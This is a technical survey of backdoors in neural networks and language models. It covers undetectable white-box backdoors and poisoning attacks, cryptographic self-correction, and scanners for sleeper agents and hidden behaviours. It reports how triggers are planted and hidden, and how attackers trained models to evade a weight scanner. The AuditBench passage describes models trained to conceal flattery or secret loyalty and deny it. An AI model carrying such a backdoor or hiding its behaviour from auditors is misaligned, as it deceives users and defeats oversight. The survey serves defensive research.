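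The white-box backdoor is well hidden, but it gives its owner no power that other people lack. To activate it, the owner adds the same key to every input, so an observer who has one input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report, crediting Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn, that someone without the key can efficiently find even better adversarial examples than the key provides. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor in a natural training method can be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

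### Deep networks and unlimited testers

The white-box theorem of 2022 covers only networks with one hidden layer and holds only against efficient testers. Bogdanov and colleagues remove both restrictions, but the network has to meet three conditions:

1. The first layer is a fixed matrix of random numbers that reduces the input from n numbers to m.
2. The other layers roughly preserve distances, so points that are close together stay close and distant points stay apart.
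3. The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, as pixel values are.

The backdoor also has a different effect. The owner can take any input and find another, some distance away, for which the model gives almost the same output, rather than changing an input slightly to get a very different output. Bogdanov and colleagues warn that such pairs could cause false positives or false negatives in sensitive systems.

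Even a tester with the weights and unlimited computing power has an advantage of at most about

√(m/n),

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. If the first layer reduces a million numbers to 100, this is 0.01. The guarantee is stronger than the usual one because it needs no assumption about what computers can do. But the advantage is not negligible in the cryptographic sense, and Bogdanov and colleagues show that an efficient tester can come close to the limit.

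The limit is also largely uninformative for networks that shrink their inputs only moderately. In a small demonstration with pictures of clothing, the first layer reduced 784 pixels to 256 numbers, so √(m/n) was 0.57. Bogdanov and colleagues leave the exact figure for networks of practical size to later work.

Without the key, under standard assumptions about lattices, no efficient algorithm can find a pair of inputs whose outputs are nearly as close together. This gives the owner the real advantage that was missing in 2022. But the key is again the difference between the two inputs, so the owner discloses the key by revealing a single pair. It is therefore still an open question whether an owner can use a white-box backdoor repeatedly without sharing it.

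Bogdanov and colleagues also propose an honest use. A company could reveal such a pair to prove that it trained a model, and anyone could check the claim with two queries. The company could use zero-knowledge proofs to prove ownership more than once without giving away the key.

### Models that people download

Many users download a finished model from a public repository, and most of these models do not have a random first layer. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extended the white-box guarantee to existing image classifiers, including convolutional networks and Vision Transformers, two of the main designs in use.

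Their main difficulty was deciding what to compare the backdoored model with, because a downloaded model is one particular set of weights and nobody knows how likely honest training was to produce it. They therefore define the clean reference as the original model with random noise added to some of its weights, small enough to leave all the model's decisions unchanged. They prove that telling the backdoored model from this noisy one is at least as hard as sparse PCA, the problem of deciding whether random-looking vectors vary slightly more along one hidden direction that has only a few non-zero coordinates. Under the usual hardness assumption for sparse PCA, a tester's advantage shrinks towards zero as the problem grows, but not necessarily fast enough to be negligible in the cryptographic sense.

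Choudhary and colleagues tested nine combinations of network and dataset. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the backdoor worked on more than 93% of triggered images. The attack reduced accuracy on ordinary images by 1.5 to about 8 percentage points, and users might notice the larger losses. Three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, equivalent to being right 56% of the time.

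Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that training would not naturally produce the noisy reference's weights. Choudhary and colleagues argue that a sound detector must not reject a harmless model, and the noisy model is harmless. But the theorem does not stop a cautious user from refusing any model whose weights seem to contain added noise, and accepting that this will sometimes exclude a harmless one. A user who can get the original model from a trusted source can compare the two files.

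Eggen and colleagues build a backdoor by strengthening a distinction the network already represents, instead of adding a foreign one. Any network that distinguishes cats from dogs, for example, must represent the difference somewhere in its internal calculations. Their attack worked on a convolutional network and a Vision Transformer with little loss of accuracy, and none of the five defences they tried removed it without making the model unusable. They show that detecting the backdoor amounts to distinguishing two unknown distributions of weights. They conjecture, but do not prove, that this is infeasible in practice when the user has no clean model for comparison.

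### An implementation

Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) showed in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* that the backdoor described in the theorem is easy to build, using two ordinary Python numerical libraries. In their main test, the real key changed 87% of the model's decisions, while a random key changed 49%, about what chance would produce. The backdoored model was 68.8% accurate and a clean one 68.4%. Six statistical tests, three on the weights and three on the model's behaviour, found no significant difference between the backdoored and clean models.

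These tests are much weaker evidence than the theorem. They also found no difference between two clean models, which suggests that they rarely raise false alarms but not that they would catch a backdoor. Collins and colleagues used inputs of at most 128 numbers, and acknowledge that they did not check whether the lattice problem is hard at that size. A specialist who knew what structure to look for might find it. The researchers also point out that someone who keeps a log of inputs might notice the owner adding the same key again and again, even if the model looks clean.

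### What poisoned data cannot hide

In the attacks so far, the attacker has trained the model or changed its weights. Many attackers can do neither, but may be able to slip examples into someone else's training data, which is called data poisoning. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that a backdoor installed only through the labels of poisoned examples cannot have the kind of protection that cryptography provides.

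The attacker starts with a secret rule that decides which inputs are triggers. Each poisoned example pairs a trigger with the malicious response, or any other input with a normal response. If the attack succeeds, the trained model responds maliciously to new triggers and normally to other inputs. Running the model on an input therefore tests whether it is a trigger, which means the training procedure has learned the rule from the examples.

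A defender with the same number of labelled examples can therefore run the same procedure and learn the rule equally well. If the attacker's procedure produces a model that misses 5% of triggers and wrongly reacts to 2% of other inputs, the defender can learn a copy of the rule with error rates no higher. The attacker cannot prevent this by choosing a rule that is too hard to learn, because the poisoned model would not learn it either.

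A secret key does not change this. If the attacker supplies the key with the input when using the model, a defender who sees the full input can read the key. If the key is in the weights, it got there through the labels, so the same argument applies. The argument does not cover Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoors because they enter through direct changes to the model or tampered random numbers.

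Kaneko tested the argument on four open language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. Each input was a list of 16 whole numbers between 0 and 1,023, and the models had to give a fixed hostile reply if the list was a trigger. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by its own secret weight, added the results and took the remainder after division by 1,024. The list was a trigger if that remainder was at least 512.

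In each test, the attacker and the defender trained the same model on equal numbers of examples. The table gives their accuracy on new lists, averaged over the four models. Guessing would give 50%.

| Trigger examples | Easy rule: attacker | Easy rule: defender | Hard rule: attacker | Hard rule: defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51% | 51% | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 57% | 55% | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 76% | 73% | 51% | 51% |
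| 10,000 | 90% | 89% | 51% | 50% |

The attacker's models reached 82% to 87% accuracy on the hard-rule examples they had trained on, but this did not carry over to new lists because they had memorised many of the examples without learning the rule. The hard rule uses only 16 numbers, so it is not secure by cryptographic standards, but it defeated the ordinary training method that both sides used.

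Other experiments used triggers closer to those in published attacks. When a trigger had to contain up to ten particular strings, the attacker and the defender needed roughly the same number of examples. For three published attacks, whose triggers depend on sentence structure, writing style or word statistics, the attacker's accuracy was 79% to 90% and the defender's was 80% to 88%. The models in these experiments are far smaller than today's leading ones, but the proof does not depend on a model's size.

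### Where the defender gets the examples

Kaneko assumes that the defender has labelled examples that include triggers, drawn from the same distribution as the attacker's. This is a demanding assumption, because someone who has just downloaded a model may not know what a trigger looks like, and a rare enough trigger may not appear in years of ordinary use. Kaneko suggests that defenders could collect triggers by deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour or by investigating an attack afterwards.

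In one experiment, the defender had to find the examples. The defender used an existing tool, Piccolo, to search the backdoored model for likely trigger strings, and labelled inputs by watching how the model responded. This worked as well as having the true labels when the trigger had one or two strings. With three to eight strings, the defender needed more examples, and with ten strings, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples.

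Recovering the rule is also different from detecting that a model has a backdoor or removing the backdoor. It does not necessarily let the defender create triggers either. If the rule worked like a digital signature, the defender could recognise triggers but not make them, which would be enough for a defender who wants to block them.

The proof covers only information that enters through labels, not training inputs that an attacker designs around a secret key. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has achieved cryptographic hardness through such inputs, however. An organisation that trains its own model on outside data, using trustworthy software and random numbers, is therefore in a better position than one that buys a finished model.

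### How far the comparison goes

Among cryptographic programs, a public function such as a signature check is the closest counterpart to an AI model, since neither needs to hold a secret key. But the function has an exact specification, so a single wrong output proves that the program is faulty. Nobody can write down a language model's correct response to every prompt, and honestly trained models often disagree. Collins and colleagues found that two clean models made unrelated decisions on individual inputs, so the researchers had to compare overall patterns instead. The calculation of how many tests a watchdog needs is valid only if the watchdog can recognise a wrong answer. A trusted copy of the model can serve as the specification, but most people who download a model have nothing to compare it with.

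Inspection also reveals less about models than about programs. A programmer who finds a signature key inside a hash function knows that it does not belong there, but nobody has such clear expectations about billions of weights. Someone with a model's weights has much more access than the black-box testers in most ASA research, yet the white-box theorems show that, for certain networks, no efficient analysis of the weights would reliably reveal the backdoor. Customers who use a model over the internet usually cannot see its weights, so an attacker needs only the black-box kind of backdoor to deceive them.

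The harm is different too. Rerandomising a message can stop a subverted program from leaking a key through it. Rerandomising the output would not help when a backdoored model approves a loan it should refuse, because the decision itself is the harm. Making the model deterministic would not help either, because it could still react to a trigger. But while a leaked key can expose messages recorded years earlier, a model's backdoor does damage only when a trigger reaches it, so anyone who can alter the inputs before the model sees them has a chance to stop the attack, even without knowing the trigger.

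## Repairing a function without finding its trigger

For some functions, a user can avoid giving a program its trigger, without knowing what the trigger is, by running the program on random inputs and computing the wanted answer from the outputs. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld developed this technique, called self-correction, around 1990 to deal with faulty programs. They paired it with a test, as Warmbrand explains in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (2003). A program that passes the test is probably wrong on only a small share of inputs, and self-correction can then deal with those.

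### Asking about random inputs

Suppose a program P should multiply its input by 7 modulo 101. It gives the right answer for every number from 0 to 100 except 50, where it returns 0 instead of 47. A user who needs the answer for x = 50, and doesn't know that 50 is a trigger, picks a random number r from 0 to 100 and computes

P(x + r) − P(r),

with all arithmetic modulo 101. If r is 20, the program receives 70 and 20 and returns 86 and 39. The difference is 47, which is correct. The method works because the function is linear, so that f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r).

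The program is wrong on one input in 101, or about 1%. The calculation can fail only if r or x + r happens to be 50. Each of these has a probability of about 1%, since x + r is just as random as r, so the answer is wrong at most about 2% of the time. This is true for every x, including the trigger. The user can then repeat the calculation with a new r and take the majority answer. With a 2% chance of error each time, the majority of three independent tries is wrong with probability at most

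3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.0012,

or 0.12%. Five tries reduce this to less than 0.01%.

A function is random self-reducible if anyone can compute its value at any input from its values at random inputs. *Systematic Use of Random Self-Reducibility against Physical Attacks* (2024) credits the form P(x + r) − P(r) to Richard Lipton and notes that every random self-reducible function has a self-corrector.

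The method assumes that the program is a fixed function with no memory. A program that had stored r could subtract it from x + r, detect x and give a false answer. To prevent this, the user would need two copies of the program that cannot communicate, like the isolated generators in the watchdog model.

A simple majority vote is guaranteed to work only if the program is wrong on less than a quarter of inputs, because each try uses two of the program's answers. *Improved Quantum Random Self-Reduction for Linear Problems* (2026) covers programs that are right on only a small share of inputs. In the easier of its two settings, the program returns a special symbol whenever it has no correct answer. This setting is useful for unreliable software but not against a subverter.

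Not every function has a suitable relation between its values. According to *Learning Randomized Reductions* (2024), experts have had to find such relations by hand for four decades. The paper presents Bitween, a tool that runs a program on random values, uses regression to guess a relation, and then tries to verify it formally.

### Repairing a hash function

A good hash function has no relation of this kind, so nobody can use its outputs at random inputs to recover an output at x that a subverter has changed. But users of a hash function rarely need the original values. They need outputs that look random and are the same for everyone who hashes the same input. In 2018, Russell, Tang, Yung and Zhou showed how to build such a function from subverted parts, provided that each part departs from its specification on only a negligible share of inputs. A watchdog can test for larger deviations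 beforehand.

The repair has three stages:

1. The subverter delivers the hash functions h₀, h₁, …, hₖ, which can all be versions of a single function.
2. The users draw k random strings r₁, …, rₖ and publish them.
3. From then on, everyone computes the hash of x as h₀( h₁(x ⊕ r₁) ⊕ … ⊕ hₖ(x ⊕ rₖ) ).

The repair would fail if the subverter knew the strings while writing the functions. They could choose a message x and alter h₁ at x ⊕ r₁, h₂ at x ⊕ r₂ and so on up to hₖ, so that the XOR of the results equals a value of their choice. By also altering h₀ at that value, they could give x any hash they liked. Each function would be wrong on only one input, which no realistic test would find. If the users draw the strings after delivery, the faulty inputs are already fixed, and the subverter has to find a message that the random strings happen to map to those inputs.

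The strings are public, so a few are not enough. With only h₁(x ⊕ r₁), the subverter could plant a trigger m, wait for r₁ and submit m ⊕ r₁. With two strings and no outer function, h₁ could return 0 on every input whose first half is m, and h₂ on every input whose second half is m. The subverter could then build a message whose two halves set off the two triggers. *Correcting Subverted Random Oracles*, the full version of the 2018 work, therefore requires more than n + 4 strings, where n is the input length in bits. For 128-bit inputs this means at least 133 strings, or about 2 kilobytes, and 134 hash calculations instead of one. The 2018 version would have needed 385 functions and 6 kilobytes.

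Ordinary self-correction uses fresh, private random numbers for each question. A hash function cannot do this because different users would get different results for the same input. It could instead use shared random strings, which a blockchain could publish in its first block or a system administrator could generate when setting up a password system.

The timing also protects programs that use the repaired hash. Chow and colleagues describe a signing program that receives only the hashes of messages. A subverter who could calculate the hash of some message z in advance could make the program output the signing key whenever it received that hash. If the users draw the strings after the subverter has delivered the signing program, the subverter cannot calculate the hash in time to build it into the program.

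The security proof needed more work. Bhattacharyya, Nandi and Raychaudhuri (2021), in *Crooked Indifferentiability Revisited*, found that the 2018 argument covered only an attacker whose queries all related to a single message. They proved the construction secure in another way and proposed an alternative that needs far fewer random bits. *Correcting Subverted Random Oracles* fills the gaps in the original argument, but its guarantee is weak at practical sizes. One term in its bound on the attacker's advantage is, up to a constant factor,

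q × √k × ε^(1/16),

where q is the number of queries the attacker makes and ε is the share of faulty inputs. If a billion random tests find no fault, a watchdog can be 99% confident that ε is below about 5 in a billion. The sixteenth root of that is 0.3, so the bound guarantees nothing. Even one faulty input among 2^128 gives 2^-8, which q and √k then multiply. The theorem shows that the repair works once inputs are long enough and faults are rare enough. It does not show that a 128-bit version is safe, although a loose bound is not evidence of an attack either.

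*Crooked indifferentiability of the Feistel Construction* (2024) extends the repair to random permutations, the idealised form of block ciphers. The Feistel construction mixes the two halves of a block over many rounds, and the repair needs more than 2000n/log(1/ε) of them. With n = 128 and ε = 2^-64, that is more than 4,000 rounds. The Data Encryption Standard used 16.

### What counts as cleaning a model

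Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, brought self-correction to machine learning. They compare it to washing hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none. The defence never looks for a backdoor, so it doesn't matter how well the backdoor is hidden. This is true even of the kind designed by Bogdanov and colleagues, which a tester with unlimited computing power may have little chance of detecting.

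Their example is a tax authority that buys a model to flag fraudulent returns. As with the bank's loan model, the supplier charges people for small changes, such as abbreviating "Street" in an address, that make the model approve their returns.

The definition of a secure defence starts from the population, meaning the distribution of real inputs together with their true labels. A mitigator is a procedure that can query the supplied model f and may also use correctly labelled examples from the population. It produces a cleaned model g. For each population there must be an ideal distribution of clean models, fixed without reference to f. For every f whose error is at most ε₀, two conditions must then hold:

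1. Security: the distribution of g is practically the same as the ideal distribution.
2. Accuracy: the error of g is at most ε₁, except with negligible probability.

The ideal distribution is fixed before the supplier chooses f, so the user must end up with practically the same g whether the supplier is honest or dishonest. A backdoor in f therefore does not carry over to g.

The strictest version measures "practically the same" by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the distance is 10^-9, the supplier can change the probability that the cleaned model approves a particular tax return by at most one in a billion. A looser version, for models that predict numbers, only requires each prediction to be within δ of an ideal one.

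A mitigator does not have to give the right answer on every input. If the law treats one unusual taxpayer differently, that exception looks just like a backdoor, and the mitigator may remove it.

### The assumption about the true labels

Goldwasser and colleagues' method requires the supplied model to be accurate on average and the true labels to follow a suitable pattern, such as a nearly linear one. The defender can check the model's accuracy on a sample of labelled cases, but generally has to assume the pattern in the labels, so only the second requirement is a security assumption.

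The guarantee depends on an assumption about taxpayers, not about how the supplier trained the model, what kind of network it is or what its weights look like. The supplier controls f and may choose the input to attack, but does not control the facts that f is supposed to predict. If the assumption is false, the guarantee no longer holds, even if the model has no backdoor.

Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. If every input's label were chosen by a coin toss, knowing one label would not help predict any other. Goldwasser and colleagues show that, in this case, a mitigator using k labelled examples and q queries would do no better than someone who ignored the model and trained on roughly k + q labelled examples.

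The comparison with training matters because a user can always discard the supplied model and train another one. That would satisfy the definition, but the user bought a model to avoid that work, so a useful mitigator has to take less work than training.

### Rebuilding the whole model

A global mitigator produces a complete new model. The one that Goldwasser and colleagues built applies when each input is a list of n values, all +1 or −1, which could stand for the answers to n yes-or-no questions. A parity is the product of some of these values, such as x₁x₃. Every function of such lists is a weighted sum of parities. For example, the majority of three values is

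½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

A function is Fourier-heavy with threshold τ if every weight is either zero or at least τ in size. The majority function is heavy with τ = ½. The mitigator works as follows:

1. It queries the supplied model to list the parities that have large weights.
2. It discards the model.
3. For each parity on the list, it estimates the weight from correctly labelled examples, by averaging the label times the parity.

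The Goldreich–Levin algorithm, originally from cryptography, does the first step. In the simplest case, the function is a single parity. Flipping one value in a random input then changes the sign of the output exactly when the parity includes that value. Repeating this on many random inputs and taking the majority result corrects for occasional false answers.

The supplier cannot change the list. If the model's average squared error is at most (τ/6)², and the heavy function fits the true labels at least as well, the model's weight for any parity differs from the heavy function's by at most τ/3. In the majority example, the four real parities therefore have weights of at least 1/3 in the supplied model and all others have weights of at most 1/6, so the mitigator can tell them apart. The new weights come only from the labelled examples, so the repaired function keeps nothing from the supplied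 model except the list.

Repairing a function can take far less computation than learning it from examples. Decision trees of depth at most log₂ n, for example, are Fourier-heavy with τ = 2/n, and the mitigator needs only polynomial time to repair them. The best-known general method for learning them takes around n^(log n) steps, or about 10^30 for n = 1,000, and researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time method exists.

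However, the supplied model has to be extremely accurate. For yes-or-no labels, the theorem allows an error rate of at most (τ/12)², which is never more than 0.7% because τ cannot exceed 1. The limit is 0.17% for the majority function and one error in 360,000 inputs for the decision trees with n = 100. Confirming an error rate as low as the latter would take about a million labelled examples. The theorem would not cover the tax model in the paper's example, which is 90% accurate. Better proofs might relax the constants, but the method fails near an error rate of τ², where the supplier can delete a parity from the model.

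### Correcting one answer at a time

A local mitigator leaves the supplied model in place and corrects its answers one input at a time, as the user needs them. Goldwasser and colleagues built one for predictions that are close to a linear function of n real numbers, where the inputs are spread evenly over a bounded region without dents or holes, such as a ball.

The formula P(x + r) − P(r) does not work here because real numbers do not wrap around as they do modulo 101. The point x* + r may lie outside the region, where nobody knows how the model behaves. The mitigator uses a line instead:

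1. It picks a random point x in the region and draws a line from x* through x to the edge.
2. It picks another point x′ on the same line.
3. It asks the model about x and x′, and extends the straight line through the two answers back to x*.
4. It repeats this many times and takes the median.

Each of x and x′ must be evenly distributed over the region on its own, so that neither is likely to be one of the model's bad inputs. Picking x′ evenly along the line would not achieve this. In a 100-dimensional ball, half the volume lies in the outer 0.7% of the radius, so x′ usually has to be near the edge too.

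The two points are then close together and may both be far from x*, which magnifies small errors. Suppose x* is at the centre, the true value at distance r along the line is 5 + 2r, and the two points are at distances 0.98 and 0.99, where the true values are 6.96 and 6.98. If the model returns 6.961 and 6.979, each off by 0.001, the line through them gives 5.197 at the centre instead of 5, an error 197 times as large.

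If the model is within δ/(20n) of the true labels on at least 99% of inputs, and a linear function fits the labels equally well, the corrected answer is within δ of that function's value at every input x*. The mitigator fails with probability at most 4e^-s and makes at most 640s queries, where s is a number the user chooses. With s = 20, it makes at most 12,800 queries and fails with probability at most about 8 in a billion. The number of queries does not depend on n, and the mitigator uses no labelled examples.

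The supplier can still decide where the answer falls within the margin of δ, which might be enough to get a borderline loan application approved. The user can limit this by adding a random offset to the answer and rounding down to a multiple of βδ. The supplier can then change the rounded answer with a probability of only about 1/β, but the margin of error grows to (1 + β)δ. With β = 10, that probability is about 10% and the margin is 11 times as wide.

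If the noise in the true labels is random and symmetric, a more elaborate version removes the bias instead. It estimates the supplier's distortion by comparing the model's answers with labelled examples, then subtracts it. The corrected answers are right on average for every x*, though any single answer may be off. In theory, this version also makes errors grow by a factor of less than n, but only when n is extremely large. For n = 10,000, the suggested setting uses about 920 labelled examples, and the proof's upper bound on the probability of failure is greater than 1.

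For a polynomial of degree d, the mitigator picks d + 1 points on the line, fits a one-variable polynomial through the answers and reads off its value at x*. The table lists the resources needed for one corrected answer. A larger s makes the answer more reliable.

| True labels close to | Labelled examples | Queries to the model | Growth of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A linear function | None | Up to 640s | 20n times |
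| A linear function plus symmetric noise | s | 2s | 1 + n ln(s)/s^(1/4) times |
| A polynomial of degree d | None | (d + 1)s | 4(80nd²)^d times |

For a quadratic function of 100 variables, errors can grow by a factor of about four billion, so the supplied model would have to be accurate to roughly ten decimal places.

Much of this growth is unavoidable if the corrected answer must be close to the true polynomial. Goldwasser and colleagues compare a function that is 0 everywhere with the polynomial (1 − |x|²)^(d/2), where |x| is the distance from the centre of a ball. With d = 4 and 10,000 variables, the polynomial is below 0.0001 on all but about 2 parts in 10^22 of the ball, but it equals 1 at the centre. A model that always answers 0 is therefore accurate for both functions, and querying it cannot reveal whether the right answer at the centre is 0 or 1.

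Even in the linear case, a mitigator that makes thousands of queries for each answer is worthwhile only if labelled examples are hard to get and queries are easy to make, because fitting a linear function of 100 variables from scratch takes little computation and only a little over 100 clean labelled examples.

### Which tasks have this structure

All the theorems assume that inputs are spread evenly over all possible values, which is true of few real datasets. Suppose a tax return consisted of 100 yes-or-no answers. Most random combinations would describe taxpayers who could not exist, such as a person with no employer who pays tax on a salary. The mitigator would have to query the model on such cases, but a supplier would have no reason to make the model accurate on them, and nobody could label them correctly.

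The labels are also a problem. A lending rule based on a few yes-or-no criteria is a shallow decision tree, but a bank that knew this could probably write the rule down. A more plausible use is a neural network that stands in for a slow engineering calculation. Engineers can choose the network's inputs and may know that the result is close to a low-degree polynomial. They can also run the slow calculation occasionally to check the network's accuracy. This is only a possible fit, since Goldwasser and colleagues prove theorems and report no experiments. They call their results preliminary evidence and leave open whether broader patterns, common in real data, would also work.

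There appears to be no published proof of this kind for a language model. Kaneko's experiments on language models dealt with a different problem, reconstructing the attacker's trigger rule. A proof would need a rule for working out the answer to one prompt from the answers to random, unrelated prompts. Arithmetic has such rules, so a user could ask a language model to multiply x + r and r by 7 and then subtract, as with P, but a calculator would be simpler. Nobody knows a similar rule for summarising a contract or finding a bug in a program.

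The proofs for self-correction work because each query, taken alone, is a random draw from the whole population. Rewording a prompt several times and comparing the answers lacks this property. Every rewording asks the same question, so a backdoor that reacts to the subject of the prompt could affect all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues make the same objection to randomised smoothing, a defence that queries a model at many points near the original input. Smoothing helps against adversarial examples in an honestly trained model, but a malicious supplier can corrupt the whole neighbourhood of a chosen input without noticeably reducing the model's overall accuracy. Self-correction avoids this because its queries are not confined to that neighbourhood.

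## Testing, filtering and retraining AI models: which defences carry over

Few language tasks have the structure that self-correction requires, but the other defences have looser counterparts for AI models. In the table, "proved" means there is a theorem, "measured" means researchers have tested the defence on particular models, and "analogy" means the only support is a resemblance.

| Defence in cryptography | Closest counterpart for AI models | What the user has to trust | Support |
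|---|---|---|---|
| Offline watchdog | Scanning a model before use | That the backdoor leaves the signs the scanner looks for | Measured |
| Detector on live traffic | Checking each input as it arrives | For the theorems, that the attacker did not choose the trigger | Proved for simple functions, measured for language models |
| Deterministic algorithms | Recomputing outputs from declared weights and a seed | The declared weights | Measured |
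| Reverse firewall | Rewording inputs | The program that rewords them | Analogy |
| Self-guarding | Retraining on clean data | The data, and that training reaches the backdoor | Analogy, with mixed measurements |
| Signed code | Hashes and records of how the model was made | The people and machines that made it | Proved for files, not for behaviour |

### Scanning a model before use

A watchdog compares a program with its specification. A language model has no specification, so a scanner looks for signs that known kinds of backdoor tend to leave.

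In 2020, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, began TrojAI, a long trial of such scanners. Teams submitted detectors, and the organisers ran them on clean and backdoored models that the teams had not seen. The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches. Weight analysis checks a model's weights for statistical oddities. It is fast, but works best on small models and when the tester has clean models for comparison. Trigger inversion searches for an input that makes the model misbehave. It needs far more computing power, but was arguably more successful, especially as models grew.

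In one round on language models, four teams' detectors separated backdoored models from clean ones perfectly. Every trigger in those models worked more than 95% of the time. Reese and colleagues then tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, and the worst result was close to guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, weaker triggers had made little difference. An attacker who can try repeatedly may be content with a weak trigger, since one that works 30% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries.

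False alarms were a persistent problem in TrojAI, partly because honest training can produce something very similar to a backdoor. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker could exploit that shortcut. A watchdog can reject any program that departs from its specification, whatever the cause, but rejecting every model with an exploitable shortcut might leave few to use.

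Microsoft researchers tested a more recent scanner on "sleeper agents", language models that behave well until a trigger phrase appears. The scanner needs only the model's files. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that such models tend to memorise the poisoned examples they learned from, and used this to find the triggers:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and collects 510 outputs under different settings. Some repeat poisoned training examples.
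2. It extracts strings that recur in these outputs.
3. It ranks the strings by their effect on the model. A trigger tends to make the output more predictable and very different from the normal reply, while the model pays little attention to the trigger when it processes the rest of the prompt.
4. It adds the ten best candidates to ordinary questions and checks whether the replies change sharply.

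The scanner caught 36 of 41 models that gave a fixed malicious reply when triggered, and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two earlier scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, on some of the fixed-reply models. BAIT tries to reconstruct the malicious reply, and ICLScan tests how readily a model learns a new backdoor from examples in its prompt.

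| Model family | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 77% | 42% | 83% |

The two older scanners did worse here than in their developers' own tests, which is a reason to expect the new one to do worse on other people's models too. The new scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would also raise none in a test of that size about one time in 18. That leaves a large uncertainty for anyone scanning a public repository with many thousands of models.

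The method also depends on the trigger being a fixed phrase that the model can leak. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested it on a model whose trigger was a theme rather than a set phrase: obsession with a fictional world such as Harry Potter's. Only 1 of 512 sampled outputs was related to the backdoor, and that output would not have triggered it.

Other audits look for hidden tendencies that may have no precise trigger. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit it. An AI investigator questioned each model 16 times and could make ten guesses each time. It found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0% with its best tool, which uses another model to write varied openings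 for the tested model to continue.

The investigator's success depended heavily on how the model had learned its behaviour. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents describing the behaviour, but the tool helped much less with models trained on example conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues' investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model well behind the current frontier, so a stronger one might do better.

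*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports success on all seven AuditBench models it tested. Of the 13 models screened, only these seven clearly showed their hidden behaviour when prompted for it. The result therefore excludes the models with the weakest behaviour, which may be harder to audit.

A watchdog's guarantee holds even if the subverter knows exactly how the watchdog tests. Scanners have a poor record against informed attackers, as Khilar (2026) demonstrated in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*. Khilar's scanner compares the suspect model's weights with those of the trusted model it came from, without running the suspect model. It measures how strongly the changes in the early layers act on each token (the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes), then checks which token stands out compared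 with a few clean models that came from the same original. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the scanner ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens.

The scanner identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, one of which had 360 million parameters. It also found most triggers when the attacker had left the scanned layers unchanged. Khilar then trained eight backdoored models with an added penalty for whatever the scanner measures. The scanner missed all eight, although their backdoors worked every time and the models were as accurate as before on ordinary questions.

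### Checking each input as it arrives

A backdoor that no scanner can find must still react when its trigger arrives. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study a defender who has the complete model and one input, and must decide whether that input is a trigger. They define a game:

1. The attacker picks a distribution of inputs and an honest function f, which answers 0 or 1.
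2. A referee draws the trigger x* at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker sees x* and picks a backdoored function f*, which gives the wrong answer on x* but differs from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The referee tosses a coin and gives the defender either f with a new random input, or f* with x*.
5. The defender accepts or rejects the input.

Both functions must come from a class the defender knows, such as all decision trees up to a certain size. Defenders can generate examples from the function they hold, but they have no clean copy to compare it with.

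The random trigger makes defence possible. Suppose every function in the class outputs 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. An attacker who knew the trigger x* in advance could choose the f that outputs 1 on x*, and an f* that outputs 1 on a different input. Whichever way the coin fell, the defender would see a function that outputs 1 on a random input, along with a second, unrelated input, and could only guess which function it was.

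The assumption fits an attacker who needs a backdoor for an input they don't control, such as a loan application a customer has already filed. Most attackers in experiments on language models invent their own trigger phrase, so the assumption does not fit them.

If the defender has unlimited computing power, the result depends on the class's VC dimension d. This is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible combination of answers. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best chance of winning is 1/2 or about

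1 − c × d × ε,

whichever is greater, where c stands for a constant factor. The defender trains a new function on about 1/(5ε) examples from the function they hold. Altered inputs are so rare that these examples probably include none, so the new function predicts what the honest one would have answered. The defender repeats this many times and rejects the input if most predictions disagree with the answer of the function they hold.

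With d = 10 and ε = one in a million, each round uses about 200,000 examples. The chance of a wrong decision is at most 15dε, or 0.015%, plus a term that shrinks as the number of rounds grows. Rare triggers are the hardest for an offline watchdog to find, but here rarity helps the defender because the new functions learn almost nothing from the backdoor.

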